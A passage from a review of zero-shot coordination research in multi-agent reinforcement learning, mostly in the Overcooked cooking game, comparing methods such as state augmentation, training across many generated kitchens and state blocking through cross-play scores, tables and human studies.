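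The choice of training pool can matter as much as the method. When the pool consisted of agents with job preferences, like the test partners, the ordinary best response scored 640 in Ring, almost level with TALENTS at 648. In an earlier version of the work, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the best response averaged only 90 points in Ring across three pools, compared with 422 in the later version. The researchers built the pools differently in the two versions, so a large lead over a baseline may partly reflect how well they set up that baseline.

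In a study with 119 people, teams scored significantly more with TALENTS than with GAMMA or the best-response agent. People also rated TALENTS above the best-response agent for trust and for how smoothly they worked together. The researchers slowed the agents to human speed because people took three or four actions in the time an agent could take ten.

### PIP and partners out of sight

Inferring a partner's type is harder when the partner keeps disappearing from view. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) adapted the TALENTS kitchens so that each player sees only a seven-by-seven square around itself. This removed most of GAMMA's advantage over Fictitious Co-Play. In the Ring kitchen, for example, GAMMA scored 48.5 and Fictitious Co-Play scored 48.3.

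Their method, PIP, changes both the generator and the agent. One encoder first learns from the combined views of both players, and a second encoder, which receives only one player's view, learns to produce similar codes. This helps the generator distinguish playing styles that look alike from one player's view. The agent also learns to predict roughly where its partner is, where it will go and what it will do next. It gets the true answers during training but relies on its own predictions afterwards.

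With 12 unfamiliar partners, PIP scored 249.0 in Open, compared with 163.3 for GAMMA and 141.6 for Fictitious Co-Play. In Ring it scored 125.8, and the next best method scored 77.3. In Forced Coordination the differences were too small to mean much. Changing only GAMMA's generator raised its score in Open to 181.6, and adding only the predictions raised it to 183.1. Most of the gain came from combining the two. Network size does not explain the gain, since giving GAMMA about as many adjustable numbers as PIP lowered its score.

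Sixty-six people then played a two-minute game with each of three agents, under the same restricted view. They averaged 476 points with PIP, 370 with the agent from Chaudhary and colleagues' method, and 356 with GAMMA. Forty-eight of them ranked PIP first.

When Yang and colleagues trained and tested GAMMA with a full view of the kitchen, it scored 143.3, no better than before, while PIP scored 256.2. Hidden information was therefore not GAMMA's main obstacle, at least in Open. The test partners still had restricted views, and the researchers suggest that such partners may search or wait when they lose sight of their teammate. An agent trained with all-seeing partners would never have met this behavior. Training with endless generated partners can therefore still leave an agent unprepared if they all see the game in the same way.

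None of the main comparisons for GAMMA, TALENTS or PIP includes a plain self-play agent. The scores show that these methods improve on Fictitious Co-Play and on one another, but not how much of self-play's failure remains.

### Teams of three and five

*Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) did include self-play. It extended Overcooked to larger teams and introduced N-XPlay, which trains several copies of one agent alongside partners from a frozen pool. In a five-player game, for example, three copies can learn together with two partners from the pool. The pool follows the Fictitious Co-Play method, with four self-play agents saved at three levels of skill. The self-play agents trained only in teams of copies.

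In two-player games, self-play did best when both players were copies of the same agent. When a stranger replaced one copy, self-play's score fell, and N-XPlay did better in two of the kitchens. In teams of five, N-XPlay scored higher than self-play on average only when at least three players were strangers. With fewer strangers, the copies could apparently do most of the work themselves. A large team can therefore score well even if its members cooperate badly with a newcomer, so putting one stranger in a team of five is a much weaker test of cooperation than putting one in a team of two.

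The best training mix also depended on the number of strangers in the team and on the kitchen. In three-player games with one or two strangers, the agents that did best had trained with the same number of outside partners. But in one five-player kitchen where everyone could work independently, self-play did best however many strangers joined.

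## Self-play started from a wider range of states, 2025

Varied training partners respond differently from a copy of the agent and also take it into states that a copy would never reach. Gessler and colleagues changed only the states, to find out how much of the gap between self-play and cross-play in the five original Overcooked kitchens comes from a lack of practice and how much from mismatched conventions.

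### The Button Game

They first illustrated the difference with a guessing game for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. One of 2N light bulbs then comes on, and Bob, who sees only the bulbs, guesses the animal. Both players get 10 points for a right guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. With the buttons and bulbs numbered from zero, the rule is

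bulb = 2 × button + pet

where pet is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. If Alice presses button 3, bulb 6 comes on for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. If she presses button 1, it is bulb 2 or bulb 3. An even number always means a cat, so Bob can be right every time without knowing which button Alice prefers.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play, using Q-learning. The pairs did well with their training partners but failed when the researchers swapped partners. No button is better than any other, so an Alice can settle on one, and her Bob then gets practice with only the two bulbs it controls. A Bob who has practised with bulbs 6 and 7 knows what those two mean but has not learned that even-numbered bulbs mean cat, so when a new Alice lights bulb 2, he can only guess. If he is right half the time, the pair's average score is zero.

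The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob saw every bulb and got a perfect score with every Alice.

The self-play agents score high with their original partners and low with strangers, as they would in a game with incompatible conventions. Gessler and colleagues contrast the Button Game with the older Cat-Dog game, where Alice can switch a light on or off, or give up some reward to show Bob the animal. Nothing about the light connects "on" with "cat", so one pair may learn that code and another pair the opposite. Even after seeing both signals thousands of times, Bob can't tell which code a stranger is using. More practice would fix the failure in the Button Game but not in the Cat-Dog game, and the scores alone don't show which of the two Overcooked resembles.

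### How state augmentation works

To find out, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with a method they call state augmentation:

1. Create ten agents with different seeds.
2. Play several games with every pairing of the ten, and store every tenth state from each game.
3. Train each agent by self-play, starting every game from a state drawn at random from the store.
4. Empty the store and return to step 2 with the improved agents, for ten rounds in all.

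Suppose two of the agents play together and leave an onion on a counter that a third agent never uses. The third agent may later start a game from that position, with a copy of itself as its partner, and learn to carry on from there. It never has to respond to what either of the other two would have done next. The first stored states come from untrained agents moving more or less at random, and later ones come from skilled agents that are not used to each other.

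For comparison, the researchers trained another ten agents by standard self-play, with the same network, PPO settings and total number of steps. The network had no memory, so neither group could learn to recognise a partner from its earlier moves. In 2021, Knott and colleagues had also used states from recorded human play as starting points for training games, but their agents trained with models of people. In the 2025 study, both groups trained only with copies of themselves, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the starting states.

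Each pairing within a group then played 500 games.

| Layout | Standard: self-play | Standard: cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
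| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

(Rounding explains why some gaps differ by a point from the scores beside them.)

The standard agents had almost no gap for the new method to close in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages. In the other three kitchens, their cross-play scores varied widely by pair. Some pairs did as well together as with their own copies, while others delivered almost nothing. With state augmentation, no pair failed completely in any kitchen.

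The result is clearest in the Forced Coordination kitchen. Training from a wider range of starting states barely changed the agents' self-play score, so they had not become better at cooking in general. But their score dropped by only 8 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 61 for the standard agents, so most of the failure in that kitchen came from unfamiliar states.

### The gaps that remain

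Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage largely explains the gap in Overcooked, and that the game is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination. The evidence in the table is stronger for some kitchens than for others. State augmentation removed 87% of the gap in Forced Coordination and 58% in Counter Circuit, but only 40% in Coordination Ring.

The raw gaps slightly understate the method's benefit, because the new agents also scored higher with their own copies, which left room for a larger drop with other partners. As a share of the self-play score, the loss fell from 55% to 26% in Coordination Ring and from 64% to 24% in Counter Circuit. However, the higher self-play scores suggest that starting in the middle of a game also helps agents discover better ways of playing, so some of the gain in cross-play may come from general skill rather than from handling the unfamiliar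 states a new partner creates.

In Coordination Ring, some of the new agents found a faster way to play and scored around 300 with their own copies, while others stayed near the old level. Fast agents then had to play with slow ones, which could account for part of the remaining gap. A rough calculation suggests that it can't account for all of it. If five agents scored 313 with their copies and five scored 225, the average and spread would match the published figures of 269 and 44. Suppose the slower player always sets the pace. Both players are fast in 20 of the 90 mixed pairings, so the cross-play average would be

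(20 × 313 + 70 × 225) / 90 ≈ 245

The actual average was 198. On these assumptions, slow partners explain about 24 of the 71 missing points, which leaves 47 for other causes.

Incompatible conventions are an obvious candidate. Gessler and colleagues suspect that Coordination Ring has two equally good strategies, and in earlier studies, players there collided because they circled in opposite directions. Agents also seem to have different habits in Counter Circuit. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* put a group of self-play agents, each trained separately in many kitchens, in the same position there, just below the right-hand pot with an onion in hand. Some preferred to go left, and others to go up and use the pot. But these habits aren't necessarily incompatible, and a good partner might work with either.

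The remaining gaps could also come from states that the agents still hadn't practised enough. The store held only a sample of positions, and the agents kept changing after each sample. So the experiment can't show how much of the 71 points is due to conventions.

Gessler and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect few problems with conventions in Overcooked. When both players can see everything, each can work out good joint plans from the current state alone. Two such players fail only if they choose plans that clash immediately. This is true of ideal players, but trained networks can do very badly even when nothing is hidden. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a fully visible game where four agents start in the centre of a small grid and have to reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways.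 Ordinary IPPO agents scored 990 out of a possible 1,000 in self-play and 77 in cross-play.

Kang and colleagues' method did much better in that game and nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Coordination Ring. An agent trains partly with copies of itself and partly with partners that lose points for coming close to a chosen state. These partners still have to deliver soup, so they learn detours. In Coordination Ring, the resulting agents scored 333 in self-play and 316 in cross-play. Without the detouring partners, the cross-play score was only 98. A large gap is therefore avoidable in that kitchen, although the same method still left a gap of 78 in Counter Circuit. The detours change both the states an agent meets and the behaviour it has to respond to, so this result doesn't show which change mattered.

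### Ten agents with one store

Gessler and colleagues never trained two different policies together, and they argue that this prevented the agents from forming shared conventions. But the agents could still influence one another through the store of states. Suppose seven of the ten agents go clockwise around Coordination Ring. Most of the stored states will then show players partway through a clockwise trip, where continuing is quicker than turning back. An agent that prefers the other direction gets most of its practice in those positions and may switch. The cross-play score would then rise because the agents' conventions had become more alike, and the researchers would wrongly credit better state coverage. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

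The agents' test partners were the same agents whose games had filled the store. Each agent had therefore practised in the kinds of positions that its future partners tend to create, which it could not do for a real stranger. The cross-play scores of 198 and 140 thus probably overstate how well the new agents would do with partners from outside the group, but this doesn't undermine the finding that the standard agents lacked practice in those positions. A stricter test would train two groups with separate stores and then pair agents across the groups.

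### Plates on the counters

Gessler and colleagues also tried the trained agents that Carroll and colleagues had put on a website for anyone to play with. These included agents trained by self-play, by population-based training and with a human model. Gessler and colleagues tried them in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, where either player can do every job. Their report of this is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect cross-play in the same kitchen.

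The agents stopped making progress when the person did something slightly odd, such as leaving plates on several counters. Some stood still in a corner, while others kept putting an onion on a counter and picking it up again. The agents could still have done every step needed to make more soup.

This is an informal observation of the agents from the 2019 project, with no count of how often it happened. But it agrees with the hand-written tests of 2021, in which unneeded dishes on the counters could make agents fail. Gessler and colleagues don't report a similar test of their own agents, and those agents' gap of only 2 points is no evidence that they would have coped any better. Gessler and colleagues think the gap is small because Cramped Room has few high-scoring strategies, so agents from different seeds never lead each other into unfamiliar situations. If so, the cross-play test in this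 kitchen never put the newer agents in the sort of state that made the older ones fail.

The small gap also depends on the training settings. Kang and colleagues' IPPO agents scored 253 in self-play in Cramped Room but only 187 in cross-play, a gap of 66. Their gaps were also larger in Coordination Ring (246), Forced Coordination (190) and Counter Circuit (126). Only the gap in Asymmetric Advantages stayed near zero. Their network had memory, and their entropy bonus was a quarter the size of Gessler and colleagues'. The bonus alone could make a large difference, since Forkel and colleagues found that it strongly affects cross-play.

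### Why partners from other seeds are an easy test

Hu and colleagues introduced cross-play as a "cheap proxy" for whether a training method could work with human partners. A low score suggests that it won't, but a high score is much less informative because the partners in cross-play come from separate runs of the same training method.

*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes cross-play within one training method (inter-seed cross-play) from cross-play between methods. In inter-seed cross-play, the test partners are new to the agent, but they learned the same game with the same reward and training method. These tests can therefore miss two kinds of weakness.

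Pairing agents trained from different seeds would not expose a bad habit that every seed shares. The 2019 self-play agents, for example, neglected the bottom pot in Asymmetric Advantages, and two agents that both ignore that pot still coordinate well.

The other failure occurs in states that no competent agent produces. Trained agents rarely leave plates all over the kitchen, because doing so earns no reward. People do it by mistake, out of curiosity, or as part of a plan that the agent doesn't know about. The cross-play score averages over the states that two trained agents reach together, so it doesn't measure how badly an agent would behave in states they never reach. State augmentation also misses such states, because its store contains only positions that the ten agents reached.

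The test needs partners that behave differently. Wolski and colleagues varied the software, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the partners are still trained agents pursuing the same score.

In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also argue that self-play agents used as test partners are neither truly unseen nor diverse. They train their own partners with added rewards or penalties for particular events in the game, so that each has its own preferences, and train a best response to each partner. Because partners that act differently may call for the same response, they select partners whose best responses differ. They then compare an agent with the best response to each partner, which allows for weak partners, as Carroll and colleagues' gold standard did. In their tests, this method gave results consistent with those from human players.

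### Cross-play rankings and games with people

Kang and colleagues' data allow a rough check of whether the methods that score best in inter-seed cross-play also work best with people. They had 40 people play one-minute games in all five kitchens with agents trained by several methods. One method, E3T, trains the agent with a copy of itself that sometimes moves at random. The first column of scores below averages their published cross-play results over the five kitchens. The second gives the average number of deliveries per game with people.

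| Training method | Inter-seed cross-play score | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking (Kang and colleagues) | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 224 | 1.4 |
| IPPO self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| Maximum entropy training | 108 | 2.1 |

The same method ranks first in cross-play and with people, but the order of the other methods is almost reversed. E3T and maximum entropy training have the lowest cross-play scores but rank second and third with people. Fictitious Co-Play ranks second in cross-play, yet its agents made barely more deliveries with people than self-play agents did.

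Asymmetric Advantages distorts the cross-play averages, because IPPO scored 499 there and maximum entropy training only 64. Without that kitchen, IPPO ranks last, as it does with people, but Fictitious Co-Play still ranks second and E3T next to last. Delivery counts are also a cruder measure than scores, and Kang and colleagues give no error estimates for them. These results are therefore only suggestive, but they are what one would expect if cross-play leaves out much of what makes people difficult partners. E3T's agents had practised with a partner that makes pointless moves, which may help them play with a human beginner but do little to prepare them for another trained agent.

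Other evidence is more favourable to cross-play. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, the same method came first when paired with agents trained from other seeds, with proxy humans and with 73 real people. But the games with people did not include plain self-play agents, and a shared winner is weak evidence that the other methods rank in the same order with each type of partner.

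*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers seldom check these rankings directly against human play. In a planned study by the same team, 100 people will each play with four types of agent, partly to test whether the cross-play ranking holds with human partners.

Gessler and colleagues limit their criticism of Overcooked to tests between agents trained by the same method. They accept that the original kitchens are harder with partners of varied skill and strategy, because such partners take an agent further from familiar states.

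## Training on many kitchens and testing on new ones

Almost all the Overcooked agents described so far were tested in the same kitchen they trained in. An agent can pass such a test by memorizing that kitchen, without learning anything that would help it in another.

Researchers had already found this problem in single-player games. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained standard agents on mazes and found that they could memorise those particular mazes. Common precautions, such as random starts, often failed to prevent this. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studied the problem with CoinRun, a platform game whose levels come from a program, which makes it easy to test agents on levels they have never seen. The remedy was to train on many more levels.

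McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to multiplayer games in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained agents on between one and 10,000 generated levels, then tested them on 100 new ones. One of the games was Capture the Flag, with two players on each team. The table gives Elo ratings, which estimate skill from wins and losses.

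| Number of training levels | Rating on a training level | Rating on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1,245 | 1,248 |
| 1,000 | 1,142 | 1,349 |
| 10,000 | 1,124 | 1,369 |

Training on more levels always improved the agents' performance on new levels, but training on more than 100 made them somewhat worse at the old one. The pattern was similar in Overcooked, where agents trained on about 1,000 kitchens scored nearly as high in new kitchens as in familiar ones.

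Mixed pairs also scored higher in new kitchens when either player had trained in more kitchens. This is weak evidence about cooperation, because a player who can find its way around a new kitchen will raise the score with almost any partner.

### Two players and two goals

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) asked whether training in many environments would also help an agent cooperate with new partners, even if it had only trained with a copy of itself.

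They started with a small game in which two players begin on opposite sides of an open grid with two green squares. The players earn 3 points for every step they spend on different green squares, and every step costs 1 point. In the standard version, both squares are equally far from both players, so the pair can divide them either way. A perfect pair takes three steps to reach the squares, losing 3 points, and then gains 2 points a step for the remaining 97 steps. Its total is 191 points, or 0.955 of what it would earn if it started on the squares.

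Ordinary self-play agents did badly with partners trained with other random seeds. Fictitious Co-Play agents did better, but failed when the squares were in new positions. Jha and colleagues then trained agents by self-play with random positions for the players and squares, but left the standard version of the game out of training. These agents scored 0.931 in the standard version with new partners.

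The results were less encouraging in a second version of the game, which added two pink squares and let players earn points by occupying either the two green squares or the two pink ones. This doubled the number of good solutions from two to four. With new partners, the agents trained on random positions scored 0.404, compared with 0.251 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.083 for ordinary self-play. The larger game may be harder to learn, but the drop would also be expected if agents trained on varied positions still had to agree on some arbitrary choices.

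### How the program builds a kitchen

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. It builds each one as follows:

1. Pick one of the five original layouts at random and remove everything except the walls and counters.
2. Place an onion dispenser, a dish dispenser, a pot and a serving area where a player can reach them.
3. Place a second set of the same objects in other free spots.
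4. Put the two players in random positions. If a barrier divides the kitchen, put one on each side.
5. Rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees half the time, and fill the space around it with walls to make a nine-by-nine grid.
6. Start again if the objects are in the same places as in one of the test kitchens.

The second and fourth steps are there to make sure that the players can always make soup.

One network controls both players, and it learns with IPPO. The difference from ordinary self-play is that the kitchen keeps changing. If J(x, y; k) is the average score of players x and y in kitchen k, then training looks for the policy π with the highest

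average over kitchens k of J(π, π; k)

Fictitious Co-Play instead keeps one kitchen k and looks for the highest

average over partners p of J(π, p; k)

Without a memory of earlier steps, the agents failed to learn or adapt well in either game, and they never scored above zero in the game with two goals.

### New partners and new kitchens

Jha and colleagues trained six agents this way, for 3 billion steps each. For comparison, they trained agents in each of the five original kitchens for the same number of steps, using self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T. In E3T, the training partner is a copy of the agent that sometimes moves at random.

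The agents trained on many kitchens had never trained on the five original ones, but they averaged 130.5 points in cross-play there, more than any of the single-kitchen agents. Another 100 million steps of self-play in the test kitchen raised their scores further, but made them worse in 100 newly generated kitchens. The Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero every time in those new kitchens.

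The zeros are weaker evidence about cooperation than the cross-play scores in the original kitchens, because an agent that has seen only one arrangement of pots and dispensers would probably fail in a new kitchen with any partner, including a copy of itself. Kang and colleagues later repeated the cross-play comparison with ten seeds per method.

| Layout | One kitchen, self-play | One kitchen, cross-play | Many kitchens, self-play | Many kitchens, cross-play | Fictitious Co-Play, cross-play |
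|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 221 | 219 | 227 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 | 499 | 283 | 251 | 479 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 203 | 175 | 166 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 112 | 81 | 140 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 82 | 52 | 107 |

Asymmetric Advantages is again the exception, because agents trained only in that kitchen already play well with each other. In the other four kitchens, training on many kitchens roughly doubled the average cross-play score, from 68 to 132, but lowered the average self-play score from about 225 to 155. The average loss from changing partners therefore fell from about 157 points to about 23.

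The results in the table also contradict Jha and colleagues' conclusion that varied kitchens help more with new partners than varied partners do. Fictitious Co-Play did better in four of the five kitchens. The two teams trained it for 3 billion steps in the first study and 30 million in the second, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. The advantage over plain self-play appears in both studies.

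### What people thought of the agents

Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people, half to play in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. People scored higher with the agents trained on many kitchens than with the self-play or Fictitious Co-Play agents, which had trained in the test kitchen itself. The difference from Fictitious Co-Play was significant (p < 0.001), but people scored highest with E3T.

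But people preferred the agents trained on many kitchens, rating them the most adaptable, most consistent and least frustrating partners. The version with extra practice in the test kitchen also got significantly better ratings than E3T (p < 0.01). The agents trained on many kitchens bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues think these agents had learned a general habit of keeping out of the way, which people appreciate but which can mean fewer soups. An agent that adapts to its partner may also score lower when that partner has a poor plan.

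Their recordings of agents playing in Counter Circuit show a similar difference. One self-play agent had learned to circle clockwise, with the top player doing more of the work, and another had learned to circle counterclockwise, with the bottom player doing more. The two struggled to play together, but an agent trained on many kitchens could play with either. It moved around more of the kitchen and spent time near both pots, while the self-play agents seemed to use at most one.

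### Whether varied kitchens produce general habits

Carroll and colleagues proposed a similar experiment in 2019, suggesting that an agent able to play in any kitchen might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. The results partly support this idea. Keeping clear of a partner and using whichever pot is convenient are habits that work in many kitchens and with many people. But agents trained on many kitchens still develop some arbitrary habits.

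The clearest evidence comes from *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, which includes a foraging game where two players must meet at one of two goals. Self-play agents trained on many goal positions did well on new positions with a familiar partner, but their scores dropped with a new partner. They had learned to find the goals but not to agree with a new partner on which one to choose.

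The same study measured how much Overcooked agents from different seeds disagree about what to do in the same state:

disagreement = randomness of the agents' averaged policy − average randomness of their individual policies

Disagreement is zero when all the agents agree on the probability of each of the six actions, and large when each agent is sure of its move but they choose different moves. Averaged over the five original kitchens, disagreement was 0.299 for agents trained on many kitchens and 0.309 for a pool of agents trained in one kitchen each. Training on many kitchens reduced disagreement in Coordination Ring, from 0.384 to 0.245, but increased it in Asymmetric Advantages, from 0.242 to 0.387.

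This disagreement makes it unlikely that varied kitchens push every agent towards the same way of playing. It doesn't measure incompatibility, because two agents can disagree about a move and still work well together. The smaller loss in cross-play may come mostly from practice in more states, which lets an agent carry on when a partner does something different. That would fit Gessler and colleagues' results with varied starting states in a single kitchen.

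### Varied kitchens and varied partners together

Agents trained on many kitchens can serve as varied training partners for another agent if they still have different habits. Jha and colleagues tried a simpler combination, in which the kitchens changed and the training partner moved at random half the time, as in E3T. The average cross-play score in the original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. The researchers suspect that the extra randomness required a larger network and longer training.

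In the 2026 study, the researchers instead built a pool of partners. They trained six agents by self-play across many kitchens and, as in Fictitious Co-Play, kept early, middle and late versions of each. They then trained a new agent with this frozen pool, again across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do. Without this task, its cross-play scores were clearly lower.

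The combined method beat Jha and colleagues' method in cross-play, in both the five original kitchens and 100 new ones, and in games with people. In the foraging game, when both the partner and the goal positions were unfamiliar, agents trained on varied goals alone scored about half as much as the new agents.

The new agents also adjusted to their partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the top pot holds two onions, the right-hand pot holds one, and the agent is carrying another. With a skilled partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearer, right-hand pot and leaves the partner to add the last one. With a weak partner, it tends to go to the top pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

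The researchers could estimate a partner's level of training from the new agent's internal activity, and their estimates became more accurate during the game. They could not do this with an agent that had trained on many kitchens but only with a copy of itself. The people in Jha and colleagues' study may therefore have been praising a general habit of giving way rather than an ability to work out what sort of player they were.

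### Kitchens with unfamiliar walls

The test kitchens in Jha and colleagues' study were only partly new to the agents, which had trained in kitchens with the same walls as every one of them. The program that generates the training kitchens takes the walls from the five original layouts and rejects a kitchen only if its objects match those in a test kitchen.

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, designed a test without this overlap. Their training kitchens start as an empty grid, to which a program adds up to 15 pieces of wall and one or two of each object. They compared four ways of choosing the kitchens:

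- Domain randomisation places everything at random.
- Prioritised level replay returns to earlier random kitchens that still seem useful for training.
- ACCEL makes small changes to earlier kitchens, such as moving a pot.
- PAIRED trains a second network to design kitchens, placing one object at a time.

The agents learned with MAPPO, a version of PPO in which all players share one estimate of future reward. The researchers then tested them in the five original kitchens. These are the average self-play scores with the best of three types of network:

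| How the researchers chose the training kitchens | Score |
|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 4.2 |
| Prioritised level replay | 0.7 |
| ACCEL | 0.6 |
| PAIRED | 13.1 |
| Training in the five test kitchens | 216.8 |

Each soup is worth 20 points, so even the PAIRED agents delivered less than one per game on average. The bottom row shows that the same network can learn all five kitchens at once, so the low scores aren't due to its size.

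Ruhdorfer and colleagues also tested the PAIRED agents with unfamiliar partners from two pools, and the teams often did only slightly better than if the agent had moved at random. This result adds little to what is known about how agents handle new partners, because the PAIRED agents could barely make soup even with copies of themselves.

The training kitchens caused part of that problem. About a quarter of the random ones were impossible to solve, and many others needed long, inefficient sequences of moves. PAIRED and the other methods tended to settle on simple, open kitchens, which gave agents little practice at working around each other. The agents later did worst in kitchens with narrow corridors or long distances between objects.

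The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their very different results:

| | Jha and colleagues | Ruhdorfer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Walls in training | Taken from the five original kitchens | Placed from scratch |
| Impossible kitchens | Ruled out by design | About a quarter of random ones |
| Length of training | 3 billion steps | About 400 million steps |
| Main test | New arrangements of objects within familiar walls | Kitchens whose walls played no part in training |

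In an earlier experiment, McKee and colleagues also used a program that placed counters from scratch, but it checked that players could make soup, and each agent trained for 3 billion steps. Those agents did nearly as well in new kitchens as in familiar ones, so unfamiliar walls alone don't seem to make agents trained this way fail. However, the same program generated both the training and test kitchens, whereas people had designed the five original layouts to require particular kinds of teamwork.

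Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained Jha and colleagues' agents and tested them in 32 other kitchens, many of them mirrored, rotated or squeezed versions of a simple room. The agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup in 43 games. In the same kitchens, PAIRED agents averaged 19.9 points and agents trained on random kitchens averaged 13.1. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. If the results hold up, Jha and colleagues' agents can apply what they learned to new partners and new arrangements of familiar rooms, but not to rooms with a different shape.

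### Imitating new kitchens by blocking states

Kang and colleagues designed their detouring partners to give an agent the benefit of varied environments without changing the kitchen, since avoiding a state is much like working around a counter that someone has moved. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination, repeats these steps:

1. Choose a state to block from those that came up earlier in training.
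2. Train a detouring policy with a copy of itself. It knows which state is blocked and loses points for coming near it.
3. Train the main agent for the ordinary reward, half the time with its own copy and half the time with the detouring policy. The main agent doesn't know which state is blocked.

The reward for the detouring policy at each step is

ordinary reward − α / (distance to the blocked state + ε)

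where α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A state covers the whole kitchen, so the distance measures how similar two situations look to the network, and not just how far a player is from a particular square.

Some states are hard to do without. If picking up a dish becomes too costly, the detouring policy can't deliver soup and is no use as a partner. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate how many points a pair would lose if a state were blocked. If that loss is ΔV, they choose the state with a probability proportional to

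e^(−β × ΔV)

At the start of training, β is 0 and every state is equally likely. By the end, β is 1, and a state with a 3-point penalty is about a twentieth as likely as one with no penalty. Partners therefore vary widely early in training and are more competent later.

### Results with state blocking

The method worked best in the game where four players must reach four different goals. Ordinary self-play agents failed there with partners trained from other random seeds, but the new agents averaged 957 points in cross-play, close to their self-play score of 982. In Overcooked, they had the highest cross-play score in every kitchen except Asymmetric Advantages, where self-play was already near the maximum. They also did best on average with partners trained by other methods.

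Kang and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. These are the average cross-play scores over the five kitchens:

| Version | Cross-play score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 279 |
| All states equally likely to be blocked | 239 |
| No prediction of the partner's next action | 226 |
| Penalty only for reaching the exact blocked state | 223 |
| No training with the agent's own copy | 145 |
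| No detouring partners | 126 |

Without the detouring partners, the method is essentially E3T and scores the same, so the detours account for most of the improvement. Removing the prediction of the partner's actions lowered the score in Coordination Ring from 316 to 193, although Kang and colleagues describe the benefit of this prediction as small.

The comparison with other methods somewhat favors Kang and colleagues' method, because they chose the size of the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, guided by cross-play scores, which are also the main measure of success. For example, they used two blocked states in Coordination Ring and one in each of the other kitchens.

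State blocking also cannot replace a method that prepares an agent for unfamiliar kitchens, because it trains a separate agent for each kitchen. Its five training runs, one per kitchen, took about 12 hours in total. Jha and colleagues' method took 44 hours on the same equipment but produced a single agent for all five kitchens.

In Kang and colleagues' study with 40 people, teams scored highest with the state-blocking agent in all five kitchens. People also collided with it least often per soup delivered and rated it highest for teamwork. Games with the state-blocking agent averaged 2.2 pickups of passed items, compared with 0.6 for games with a self-play agent. In one game in Counter Circuit, a person passed an ingredient across the counter to a self-play agent, which ignored the ingredient, bumped into the person and kept working alone. When someone did the same with the state-blocking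 agent, it took the ingredient and went on to deliver the soup.

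## More randomness during training: the entropy coefficient, 2025 to 2026

Most of the remedies so far add something to self-play, such as a pool of partners, a store of starting states or a generator of kitchens. Forkel and colleagues instead trained agents with plain IPPO and only raised the coefficient on the entropy bonus, which many implementations already include. In two-player Hanabi, their agents scored more than 24 points out of 25 with partners trained from other random seeds, higher than any earlier specialised method.

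### What the coefficient does

Entropy measures how random a choice is. If a policy gives each action a the probability p(a), then

entropy = −( sum over all actions of p(a) × log p(a) )

An agent's entropy ranges from 0, when it is certain of its move, to log 6 (about 1.79), when it chooses evenly among Overcooked's six actions. PPO multiplies the entropy by a coefficient α and adds the result to the quantity it maximises. Researchers usually keep α small. In the earlier Overcooked studies that Forkel and colleagues knew of, α was never above 0.1 for IPPO and was sometimes as low as 0.005.

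The coefficient also determines how strongly the agent favours good actions once training has settled. Let Q(a) be the average future reward after action a, given how both players currently behave. In the idealised case that Forkel and colleagues analyse,

p(a) is proportional to e^(Q(a) / α)

With a small α, the agent takes the best action almost every time, and as α grows, it spreads its choices more evenly. The effect of a given α depends on the size of the rewards and on details of the algorithm, so values from different games are not comparable.

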